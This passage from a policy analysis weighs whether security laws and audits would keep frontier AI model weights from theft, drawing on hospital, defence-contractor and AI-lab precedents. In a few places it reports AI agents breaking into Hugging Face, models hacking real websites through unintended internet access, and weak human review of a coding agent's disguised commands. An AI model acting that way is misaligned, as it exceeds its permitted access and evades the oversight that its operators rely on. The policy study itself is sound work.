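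The federal deadlines also became outdated. Three weeks to repair a flaw was ambitious in 2022, but in June 2026 CISA replaced the directive with a new one, 26-04. One reason it gave was that artificial intelligence may shorten the time between the release of a repair and the first attack (CISA, 2026). Agencies now have three days to repair the most dangerous flaws, such as a listed flaw that attackers can exploit automatically on a public-facing system, and 14 or 60 days for many others. In some cases they must also check whether an attacker got in before the repair.

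CISA has already used the shorter deadline. On Tuesday, October 27, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies had two days to address flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, has also told providers to adopt matching rules by December 7 (FedRAMP, 2026).

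The old deadlines did become outdated, but one agency replaced them with a single document. The HIPAA Security Rule has very few specifics that could become outdated, and the attempt to add some has been pending since January 2025. How quickly a specific rule becomes outdated may matter less than who can rewrite it. Only a legislature can change a number written into a statute, but a statute can instead let an agency set the number and require the agency to review it every year.

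The other objection is that following lists crowds out judgement. One organisation that worked with Stevens and colleagues had a tenth of its workforce working only on compliance, and some of those people could have been looking for problems that no standard mentions. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that the new directive ranks flaws one at a time and does not account for how an intruder moves on afterwards, by using accounts with more privileges than they need. BeyondTrust sells tools for managing such privileges, so Greene has an interest in the point, but it is still a good one, since the intruders at Change Healthcare began with an ordinary staff password.

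Crowding out is most likely when a law protects firms that follow the list from liability. Ohio passed such a law in 2018, which protects a business from liability over a data breach if it has suitable controls in place, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes the appeal of this approach to people who want a quick fix for software liability. The protection may well bring careless firms up to the standard, but it also gives careful firms less reason to exceed it, because spending more would not protect them any further in court.

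Some evidence suggests that not all firms stop at the minimum. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) studied organisations in sectors such as electricity and healthcare that add their own measures where they think the compliance rules fall short. Kwon and Johnson's hospital findings are consistent with this, since compliance improved security at hospitals where it was immature and made no difference where it was mature. A short list of specific demands seems to help mainly the firms that would otherwise do very little.

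For top firms, a threat-led test works better than a list of required controls, because hired attackers can exploit weaknesses that the list omits. But the test can't replace the list. A scan can find a missing software update overnight, so a twelve-week exercise to find one wastes skilled hackers' time, and there aren't enough of them to test every hospital and mortgage lender.

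## Does evidence from hospitals and banks apply to model weights?

Evidence from hospitals and banks is a fair guide to how firms behave when a law lets them certify their own compliance, and to how well security rules stop ordinary thieves, but it says little about whether a rule would stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing one particular file. The closest precedent for that threat is American defence contractors, which hold data that foreign states want and have had to follow a detailed security standard since 2017. Auditors repeatedly found contractors that didn't follow it, and nobody seems to have shown whether it reduced theft.

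### A few rich firms instead of thousands of ordinary ones

HIPAA covers organizations ranging from small doctors' offices to national insurers, while very few companies can afford to train a frontier model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expected that regulators could focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

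The federal office that enforces HIPAA could audit only a tiny fraction of the organisations it oversees, but a regulator overseeing ten developers could inspect all of them every year. The cost objections that have slowed the stricter HIPAA rule are also weak when applied to a company with $500 million in revenue.

The wealth of AI developers is also a reason to expect less from a law. In hospitals, compliance helped only where security was immature. Frontier developers employ experienced security teams, so a rule requiring a second login factor would probably change little at most of them. It might still catch an oversight, as it could have at Change Healthcare, which belonged to one of the largest companies in America. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, points out that somebody got into OpenAI's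 internal messaging system in 2023 and saw details of how its AI systems were designed. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company had reached SL3 on RAND's scale, but that may have changed in the two years since.

The hospital results therefore suggest that a minimum standard would do little to protect weights. A standard well above what developers already do might achieve more, but no hospital or bank has had to meet a standard that far above its existing practice.

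### Criminals after records, states after one file

A criminal who wants patient records can steal them from any of thousands of hospitals and will usually pick an easy one. If one hospital tightens its logins, the criminal may go to another. In a study comparing the two hospitals, the tighter logins will appear to have prevented a breach, although the country has had just as many. Some of the benefit that researchers measured in hospitals and banks may come from attacks moving elsewhere in this way.

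A state that wants a frontier model has perhaps ten developers to target, and if only one of them has the model it wants, it will keep trying there. A security improvement that sends a criminal elsewhere may delay a state by only a few months. If several developers have equally good models, the state can target the least guarded one, so a single careful developer does little for the country's security. That is an argument for a law that binds all of them.

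States also have more ways to break in than ordinary thieves do. The best-supported controls, such as a second login factor and prompt software patching, stop thieves who rely on stolen passwords and known software flaws. Intelligence services also use these methods where they work, rather than waste a secret flaw, so the basic controls are still necessary. But if those methods fail, they can bribe an employee or use a flaw that nobody else knows about. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) describes an attack that works out the architecture of a small AI model solely from the power its hardware consumes.

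Arnold, a political scientist, argues that transparency rules can't stop spies, and that asking companies to defend themselves against a state "is a recipe for failure." For the riskiest models he wants government-audited data centres, federal vetting of staff, and a classification system that treats the models as state secrets. His opinion article gives no evidence that such measures would work, and RAND's experts disagreed about whether they would. The studies of hospitals and banks can't settle the question, because they didn't measure attacks by states separately.

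### A file that can stay in a few places

Access to weights is easier to restrict than access to patient records, and this is the difference that most favours a security law for weights. Hospitals have to keep records available to nurses, doctors, billing clerks and contractors at all hours, while a developer can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and let most staff use the model without having access to the file.

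Keeping model weights on only a few machines makes an audit more reliable, because the auditor can examine every machine that is supposed to hold them instead of a sample. In other industries, a firm that shrinks the part of its network that auditors check may only be hiding problems. A regulator should want an AI developer to shrink that part, provided somebody also searches the developer's other machines for stray copies of the weights.

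The file's size also helps, because a defender who cuts off the transfer halfway through may lose nothing of value. A thief can sell a tenth of a hospital's records, but a tenth of a model's weights may not run unless it happens to be the most useful of the model's partly separate "experts". A thief who copies the whole file, however, has the whole model, whereas an intruder in one employee's mailbox gets only the records in it.

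Developers can choose to keep weights in few places, but they have commercial reasons not to. A developer with hundreds of millions of users runs copies of its model in many data centres, some belonging to other companies. It also has unfinished versions, compressed versions, and smaller models trained on the large model's answers. A law would have to define which of these count as the weights.

### A loss that nobody can cancel

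Identity theft fell slightly after notification laws passed, probably in part because victims protected themselves, for example by cancelling their cards. A developer has no equivalent way to cancel stolen weights, so a notification law could help only by pressing firms to spend more on security. A law that only copied the notification rules for personal data would probably do less to prevent weight theft than those rules did to prevent identity theft.

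A theft of model weights is permanent, so preventing even one is worth a lot. Many hospital breaches expose data that never leads to fraud, so a rule that reduces breaches slightly may not be worth its cost. But if a model is dangerous enough, even a small reduction in the risk of theft could justify a very expensive rule.

### Who pays for the theft

Most of the harm from a hospital data breach falls on patients. An AI developer has more to lose than a hospital, because a thief can use a model that was expensive to train. According to Arnold, supporters of light regulation argue that developers already have strong incentives to behave responsibly.

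How much business a developer loses when its weights are stolen depends on the thief. If the weights leak onto the internet, or a competitor starts selling a service based on them, the developer loses customers. If an intelligence service runs the model secretly, the developer may lose none, although the harm to the public could be much greater.

Suppose a theft would cost the developer $500 million and the public $5 billion, and a security control would cut the chance of a theft from 5 percent a year to 3 percent. The control is worth $10 million a year to the developer (2 percent of $500 million) and $100 million a year to the public. If it costs $8 million a year, the developer will buy it without any law. If it costs $40 million, the developer won't, even though the total benefit would exceed the cost.

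The figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever the public stands to lose more than the developer. A mandate makes the most difference for controls that cost more than they would save the developer, such as RAND's hardware limits on outgoing data. The rules for hospitals and banks mostly required cheaper controls, such as a risk assessment or a second login factor. There is therefore the least evidence about the controls that a law on weights would most need to require.

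### What reporting a theft could still do

A report can still warn other developers. Suppose a developer finds that an intruder reached its weights through a flaw in a remote-login product. Other developers may use the same product and may be the thief's next targets. If they hear about the flaw that day, they can switch the product off.

A government could prepare for how a thief might use a stolen model. If the model is good at finding software flaws, government agencies could run the original on their own systems and fix the flaws it finds before the thief's copy finds them.

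A report would also expose weak security to someone with the power to act on it. Kesari's results for states where firms had to notify a regulator are the best hint that this matters. Most of these benefits don't require the report to be public. A confidential report could be quicker and more candid, and the thief wouldn't learn from it that the developer had noticed. But it also wouldn't embarrass the firm, so the firm would have less reason to prevent a theft it would have to report.

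Governments also need to warn developers, because an intelligence agency that watches a foreign state might learn about a theft before the victim does. The Cipher Brief's article recommends that American agencies identify states' attempts to target developers and quickly pass on what they learn, and that the industry set up a centre for sharing information about threats. A law that only requires companies to report wouldn't produce the warnings or the centre.

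A reporting duty doesn't help with a theft that nobody notices. Arnold cites a report in which the firm Gladstone AI argues that Chinese intelligence probably already has ways to get at weights. Gladstone could be right even though no theft has been confirmed, and a law that relied on developers to report what they knew would leave us just as uncertain.

Such a law could make things worse, because a developer with poor logs will rarely have anything to report. A legislature could reduce that problem by also requiring developers to log every access to the weights and every large transfer out of the network, and by having an outsider check that the logs exist.

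### Why a count of thefts won't show whether a law works

Suppose each of ten developers has a 5 percent chance of having its weights stolen in any year. Over ten years, or 100 developer-years, we should expect 5 thefts (100 × 0.05). A law that halved the risk would reduce that to 2.5. The actual number could easily differ from the expected one, as the table shows.

| Thefts in ten years | Chance with no law | Chance with a law that halves the risk |
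|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 12% | 54% |
| Three or four | 32% | 35% |
| Five or more | 56% | 11% |

Two or fewer thefts would make the law look successful, but that would happen about one time in eight even without a law. If a law did halve the risk, there would still be five or more thefts about one time in nine, and the law would probably be called a failure. Three or four thefts would be almost no evidence about whether the law worked, because they are about equally likely with no law and with a law that halves the risk.

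Waiting longer doesn't help much. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), researchers would need about 900 developer-years without the law and another 900 with it, which would take ten developers 180 years. Nor could researchers compare places with and without a law, as they did for notification laws, because the same few companies do business in all of them.

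The calculation also depends on three generous assumptions. The first is that one theft doesn't make another more likely, but a state that discovers a working method might use it on three developers in a month. The other two are that attackers don't improve and that we hear about every theft.

Suppose instead that developers notice only one theft in five. The expected number of known thefts in ten years is then 1 without the law and 0.5 with it. The chance of no known thefts is about 37 percent without the law and about 61 percent with it, so a clean record would be weak evidence that the law worked. If the law also led developers to keep better logs, and so to notice two thefts in five, the expected number of known thefts would be 1 with the law as well. The law would then seem to have done nothing, even though it had halved the number of thefts. Breach counts are misleading for the same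 reason.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public unprotected if they wait for conclusive data. Governments that waited for conclusive data on thefts of weights would never get it.

### What to measure instead

Threat-led tests can happen much more often than thefts. If the hired attackers reached the weights in 60 percent of tests before a law and 30 percent after it, researchers would need only about 42 tests in each period to detect the difference by the same statistical standards. If government hackers tested ten developers every quarter, as IFP has proposed for important AI systems, they would carry out 40 tests a year, and researchers would have enough tests in about two years instead of 180.

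Repeated tests of the same developer give similar results, so the real number would be somewhat higher. The testers would also have to be equally skilled before and after the law, which is difficult to ensure when AI is making attackers better every few months. Unlike the shortage of thefts, these problems are manageable.

Several other measurements would show whether a law had changed practice:

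- how long the defenders take to notice a test intrusion, and how much data has left by then
- how many people and machines can read or copy the weights, compared with the number the developer has promised
- how many copies a search finds outside the approved stores
- how quickly the developer fixes a known flaw on a system connected to the weights

An outsider could check all of these. They measure how hard the weights are to steal, which isn't the same as how often somebody steals them. A developer might learn to defend against the testers' favourite methods and stay open to others, so the testers would have to keep changing their methods. Even very good testers may not know about the secret flaws that a major intelligence service can exploit, or have its patience or its ability to bribe people. A developer that fails these tests is certainly vulnerable to a state, but one that passes may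 be too.

### Defence contractors and the rule they certified for themselves

The Pentagon relies on about 200,000 companies for goods and services, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), and roughly three quarters are small businesses. Many hold controlled unclassified information, sensitive government information that isn't secret enough to classify. American intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that foreign states were targeting these companies to get sensitive information. Foreign states are also the thieves that matter most for model weights, and a contractor can't take back a stolen weapon design, just as a developer can't take back a stolen model.

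Contractors holding this information have had to follow a NIST standard, SP 800-171, since 2017, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The standard's 110 requirements cover matters such as staff training and a second login factor. For eight years the government mostly relied on contractors to report their own compliance.

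The Secretary of Defense asked for an early check, which became the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019). *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a notice from the defence trade association NDIA, says that contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018. It adds that the auditors picked 26 contractors but could evaluate only nine. FedScoop's *DOD must clear up some cybersecurity rules for contractors, IG audit says* reports that the auditors found failures in basic practices, including requiring a second login factor, using strong passwords and reviewing activity logs. According to Inside Defense, the armed services and defence agencies had no process for verifying that contractors had the required controls.

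According to CSIS, the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors in 2022 and found all ten in violation. Their security may have been better than that suggests, because missing a single requirement violates the standard. A contractor with a 97 percent chance of meeting each of the 110 requirements would meet all of them less than 4 percent of the time (0.97^110 ≈ 0.035). The audits covered 19 contractors in all, too few to estimate how common serious failures were. But in 2019 some contractors lacked a second login factor, even though they had good reason to expect attention from foreign spies.

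False certification did carry some legal risk. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*, a post on a security company's blog, mentions settlements of $4.6 million with MORSE Corp and $875,000 with Georgia Tech Research Corporation, and argues that a contractor can be liable for a false certification even without a breach. Settlements don't bind later courts, but the legal threat to contractors looks more serious than the one hospitals faced, where judges held that individual breaches didn't make an attestation false. A contractor certifies that it meets 110 specific requirements, which makes a false statement easier to prove.

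### The stalled move to outside certification

The Pentagon responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which it established in 2020 and simplified in 2024. CMMC kept the NIST requirements and added a way to check them. It has three levels:

| Level | What the contractor holds | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
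| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or, for defence-related information, an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 110, plus 24 meant for state-backed attackers | Government assessors, every three years |

At Level 2 of CMMC, outside assessors would read a contractor's policies and records, interview its employees and test selected controls. The assessors must first pass a government assessment of their own systems. But the contractor would still have paid its assessor, about $31,000 for a small company, so CMMC kept part of the arrangement that made pollution auditors lenient in Gujarat.

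CMMC began on November 10, 2025 with a phase in which contractors could assess themselves. Outside assessments were due to become widespread a year later, but the Pentagon suspended that second phase on July 13, 2026. The Department of War's announcement, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), cites the cost to small businesses and a shortage of assessors. GAO counted 92 approved assessment organisations and 633 certified assessors at the end of 2025.

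Contracting officers also had to remove requirements for Level 2 outside assessments and Level 3 government assessments from existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Contractors must still follow the NIST standard. For now the Pentagon is relying on self-assessments and a few checks of its own, according to Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026).

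The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told a conference in September that "Compliance doesn't equal security," and complained that CMMC checked contractors at one point in time while threats kept changing. That is a fair criticism of an assessment done every three years, but a weak reason to return to self-assessment, which also checks contractors at one point in time and is done by a less reliable assessor.

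The cost argument is also weaker than it looks. CSIS notes that some critics confuse the cost of the assessment with the cost of the security, which contractors should have been paying for since 2017. The Pentagon estimated that a small company's first outside assessment would cost about $102,000, including its own staff time, while the Small Business Administration estimated that total costs could reach $594,000. Much of the difference is the cost of adding security that should already have been in place.

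A Pentagon task force has since read more than a thousand responses from industry. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* lists some of them, including clearer guidance for assessors, a newer version of the NIST standard and a narrower restart of the second phase. The Pentagon had approved none of these by the end of October.

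MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by the security company Redspin in which most respondents were still working towards Level 2 certification or already had it. People who answer such a survey are probably more interested in certification than the average contractor. Two other vendor surveys, covered by Kovacs (2026) in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, are less encouraging.

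### Did the defence rules reduce theft?

There seems to be no published estimate of how much SP 800-171 or CMMC reduced theft by foreign states. Contractors reported 248 incidents, about six a month, but that count leaves out any they failed to notice or chose not to report. The inspector general's audits looked for missing controls, so they can't show how much anyone stole. Outside certification had barely started when the Pentagon suspended it, so there is nothing to evaluate yet.

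The Pentagon doesn't seem to know which controls work either. When it suspended the second phase, it asked contractors which of the NIST controls meaningfully reduce risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The controls had been compulsory for about nine years by then.

We therefore can't conclude that the standard failed to stop spies, because many contractors may never have fully implemented it. The defence record is better evidence about self-certification than about the standard itself. The information was valuable, the likely thief was a state and false statements led to settlements in the millions, yet auditors still found firms without basic controls. Most of those firms had far less money and expertise than a frontier developer, so the record doesn't prove that developers would do the same. But it weakens the argument that a firm will protect something properly just because the national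 stakes are high.

Several of CMMC's problems wouldn't affect a law on weights. Even the highest cost estimate, $594,000, is 0.12 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest developer that US state laws count as large, although controls strong enough to stop a nation-state attacker would cost much more. A shortage of assessors matters less when there are ten companies to assess instead of tens of thousands. Harper also describes complaints that the government marks its sensitive information inconsistently, which leaves contractors unsure what to protect. A developer would not have this problem with its weights, because it knows which file holds its best model.

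Level 3 comes closest to what a law on weights would need, because it adds controls aimed at state attackers and uses government assessors for a small number of important firms. It was due to begin in November 2027, but the suspension has put that date on hold along with the rest.

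## Would the current AI laws make weights harder to steal?

The current AI laws would probably make model weights only slightly harder to steal. The leading developers already list most of the controls that a law could easily name, and Anthropic says no developer defends reliably against the most capable attackers. California, New York and Illinois make each company keep its own promises, but Anthropic and OpenAI have put their more ambitious promises in separate, voluntary documents. The EU's Code of Practice could do more, because a company that signs it must name the attackers its defences are meant to stop. Its effect depends on whether the European Commission challenges companies that name too few.

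### What developers promise now

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, the company designed its weight protections to stop criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It did not design them to stop sophisticated insiders, as well as state attackers who combine previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, meets that higher standard. The existing controls might still stop some of those attackers, but the company doesn't claim they will.

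Anthropic lists ten controls, including a limit on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, physical security keys, and a fresh login every hour for staff with powerful cloud accounts. Several match what RAND's experts proposed for SL2 and SL3. Six of the ten have caveats, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and didn't identify the six, so a reader can't tell whether, for example, two-person approval has exceptions.

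OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to serve as both its framework under California's law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The document lists encryption, a second login factor, approval by several people, staff screening, limits on outgoing connections and outside penetration tests, along with the security certificates SOC 2 and ISO 27001. OpenAI doesn't name any attacker that these measures should stop.

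*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluator METR, covers policies from twelve companies and treats weight security as one of their shared elements. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended security in line with RAND's levels, from about SL2 for a model that could help with a chemical or biological attack to about SL4 for one that could automate AI research. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to protect a model with critical risks as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. xAI said in 2025 that its security could stop a motivated thief who didn't work for a state.

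### Promises that changed

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). Among insiders, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. A rewritten footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic first released models under the ASL-3 safeguards that same month.

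Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had previously presented SL4 as a standard it would have to meet before its models passed a certain capability level, and had implied that it would pause if it couldn't. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that SL4 is now only an industry-wide recommendation and that Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause. The company kept its existing protections. It argues that a careful developer that slows down alone will fall behind less careful ones.

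Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), recommends that the industry have security roughly in line with SL4 once AI can dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10, 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models, so by its own recommendation the industry now needs about SL4. At that threshold, Anthropic itself has committed to completing some ambitious security research, logging and monitoring its AI development, and continuing to test its models and safeguards, but not to reaching SL4.

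OpenAI has also made its safety promises conditional on what its rivals do. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, however, it moved toward stricter rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety document after its agents broke into Hugging Face and after it found that its coming model Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. These steps are mainly meant to stop models from breaking out,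 but some, such as tighter network controls, should also make it harder for a thief to get weights out.

### How outsiders grade the promises

Outside graders have given developers poor marks. In July 2025 the French non-profit SaferAI scored companies' risk management and gave Anthropic the highest mark, 35 percent. OpenAI got 33 percent, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict regulation of AI, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. Both organisations graded safety as a whole, mostly from documents and other public evidence. Neither tried to break in, so a high score wouldn't show that a company's weights are hard to steal.

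Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked Anthropic's 2026 changes but came to see them more positively because the company now publishes regular risk reports and a list of safety goals with dates. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that helps oversee the company could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not.

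### Publishing a description

A duty to publish a description changes little at Anthropic or OpenAI, which published safety policies before any law required it. The duty also requires little. A company at SL2 or SL3 could truthfully publish most of OpenAI's list, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how much outgoing data it allows or how many people can read the weights.

Other companies can start from a template. METR (2025) published example text for a framework, drawn mainly from the EU Code and partly from California's law, and released it into the public domain. The template is useful to a small company with no safety staff, though METR warns that it does not believe the text "reduces risks to acceptable levels". But health organisations sent federal auditors policies copied from a trade association, and if a law requires only a document, some companies will copy their frameworks too.

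The most informative facts about Anthropic's security came from its Risk Report, where it named the attackers it doesn't claim to stop. The state laws don't require companies to disclose this, but they easily could. The disclosure would reveal little, because an intelligence service can already guess that no company is ready for its attacks.

### Keeping to one's own framework

The duty to comply with a published framework is the strongest part of the state laws, since it lets an attorney general sue over a broken promise. Its weakness is that the company decides what to promise. Anthropic deals with the legal requirements in separate compliance documents and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Similarly, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* meets what it calls baseline legal requirements, while its *Preparedness Framework* covers cases in which its practices go further.

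This is sensible legal practice, but it lets a company drop its boldest security goals without changing the framework that the state can enforce. Even if the goals were in the framework, the company could remove them by publishing the new text and a reason within 30 days. Such a rule would not have stopped Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, because Anthropic published its reasons.

Making every promise binding could backfire, because a company that faces a $1 million penalty for missing a security goal might write an easier one. Williams and Freund describe a similar problem with Anthropic's old policy, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the declaration would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

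The compliance duty might do more about safeguards that exist on paper but don't work. Anthropic has software that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, this software didn't run on any traffic from the contractors who rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. According to rud.is, the setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the log of what the software would have blocked, so nothing alerted the company. Anthropic later searched the surviving transcripts and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

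A similar gap could open in the controls on weights. A team might exempt one server from the limit on outgoing data for a week and forget to end the exemption. If the company promised in its framework to apply the limit to every server that holds weights, that is a violation. But somebody has to find it, and California law doesn't assign anyone outside the company to look. In the contractor case, Anthropic took eleven months to find its own mistake.

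### The Illinois audit

From 2028, Illinois will require a yearly outside audit. Anthropic already commissions a yearly third-party review, but limits it to the policy's main procedures and excludes "substantive outcomes". The Illinois audit adds legal force, access to unredacted documents and a published summary. It still checks the company against its own framework, so a vague framework is easy to satisfy. For example, OpenAI writes that granting access to model parameters "may be monitored and logged", so an auditor who finds no log can't call that a deviation.

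An auditor can test a more specific promise. If a company promises to require a fresh login every hour for powerful accounts, the auditor can leave a session open for 61 minutes and check whether it still works.

Two-person approval is harder to audit because the record can look perfect even if nobody reads the requests. Anthropic described a comparable problem in its February 2026 Risk Report. Its coding agent asks an employee to approve certain commands, but the company found this review weak even against simple attempts to disguise a command, probably because almost everything employees see is harmless. Similarly, an approver who has accepted 500 legitimate requests to copy weights may well accept a malicious one. The auditor could test for this by planting a suspicious request and counting how many approvers refuse it. The Illinois act allows this test but doesn't require it.

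The developer picks and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat before the reform, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient despite the act's bans on conflicts of interest. Anthropic's stricter rules for reviewers of its risk reports exclude teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, and require its trust to approve the choice. Illinois could go further without new funding, because large developers already pay to administer the law. The state could add the audit fee to what it charges them, choose the auditor itself and have a second firm repeat a sample of the tests.

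### Reporting a theft

The state reporting rules would do almost nothing about a theft by spies because, with narrow exceptions, companies must report a theft only once it has led to death or injury. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several models, including the unreleased Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. They never reached the weights, but if they had copied them and hurt nobody, the main reporting clause in California's law would not have applied. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the incident in August.

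Removing the injury condition would add little work for developers, since thefts of weights should be very rare. Some developers would accept the change, and Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal would make the theft of weights reportable in itself. Lawmakers would need to word the duty carefully, because "unauthorized access" could include an engineer who opens the right file a day after a permission expired, and an agency that receives hundreds of such reports may miss the important one. Requiring a report only when weights leave the approved machines or an outsider gains access to them would avoid most of this problem.

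A broader duty would still produce reports only of the thefts that a company notices. Mowshowitz cites a case from the August report in which a test had given Anthropic's models unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. In three of those instances, a model hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after the OpenAI incident. Weights may be under far stricter controls than a test environment, but a company that can miss that much outgoing traffic in one place could miss it in another.

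### The EU Code's security goal

Under the Code, a company specifies which attackers it intends to stop, and the required minimum includes insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may promise more in the documents it sends to the Commission, or it may read the Code's minimum as covering only ordinary insiders, such as a disgruntled clerk. The Commission can ask which. Californian officials have no comparable standard to hold a company to.

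The Code also requires a company's security goal to cover any other attackers it should expect, given what its models can do. Anthropic held its model Mythos 5 back from general release because tests showed a large jump in hacking ability, and at least one intelligence service very likely wants such a model. On a strict reading, the company must therefore defend against states. Anthropic says no developer can reliably do this, in which case every signatory with a comparable model would fall short.

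The Commission is unlikely to restrict the sale of all the best models in Europe over this. It could more plausibly accept weaker security for now in return for a plan with dates, and then check that companies meet them. That would protect weights better than anything in the American state laws. If the Commission instead accepts any goal that a company writes down, the Code will only lead companies to write another description of their security.

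Independent testing under the Code has a similar gap. A signatory brings in outside reviewers where it lacks the expertise itself, and a company with hundreds of security engineers will seldom conclude that it does. In the European financial sector, regulators decide which firms must undergo testing by hired attackers, and they follow the test from the start. The AI Act gives the Commission power to evaluate models, but nobody has to run scheduled test attacks on the systems that hold the weights.

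### Transparency first, or inspectors first?

Supporters of the state laws see them as a first step. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. Security rules do become outdated, but an agency can update them, as CISA did with its repair deadlines.

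Security is also where transparency works worst. A company loses nothing by publishing everything about how it tests a model for bias, but it has to redact its security measures, and the public can't judge them from what remains. That is the best argument for an inspector who can read the unredacted text in confidence.

The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, takes up that argument in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that because companies hold most of the expertise, the law should let them design their own practices and have government bodies verify their claims. It adds that California still has to strengthen its system for outside assessment and make sure the state gets enough information about serious incidents. Since then, one of the writers has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic,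 and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI. Those ties matter less than they might, because the paper asks more of both the companies and the state.

A company with weak security could pass a "trust but verify" check on its weights by describing that security accurately. Anthropic could pass today by proving that its security stops criminals but not states. That would be useful to know, but it wouldn't make the weights any safer from states.

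Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, therefore wants the federal government to set binding standards for each developer's framework. Under its August 2026 blueprint, ARI (2026), government examiners would check every developer at first. Government-accredited private verifiers would be added later, once their market can resist capture by the companies it checks. Evidence from older sectors favours that order, because private checkers chosen by their clients did badly in the card industry and in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act would use private auditors from the start.

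Qualified examiners are scarce, as the Pentagon found with its contractors. Ten developers would need far fewer of them, but anyone who can judge the security of a frontier data centre can also earn a great deal by working in one. Developers may give outside examiners some access voluntarily. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators inside the company, and plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support them, including who should pay (Anthropic, 2026). But it describes these people as evaluators of models, and they may not know how to test a network.

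Others would rather the government helped developers than inspected them, either with intelligence warnings, as The Cipher Brief's article proposed, or with quarterly test attacks, as IFP proposed. No company can buy either service. But a developer might refuse the help if it feared that the testers would report their findings to a regulator or develop their own interest in the model. Bank regulators address the first problem by agreeing on the scope of each test in advance and then requiring a repair plan, which is less threatening than a fine.

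### Do developers need a law?

As sceptics argue, developers have a strong incentive to guard weights that were expensive to make, which explains why the leading companies paid for SL2 and some SL3 controls without a law. But that incentive clearly isn't enough to get them to SL4. Anthropic recommends the higher standard but says in its policy that it can't commit to meeting it alone, and that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are adequate. OpenAI has also reserved room to loosen its requirements if rivals do less.

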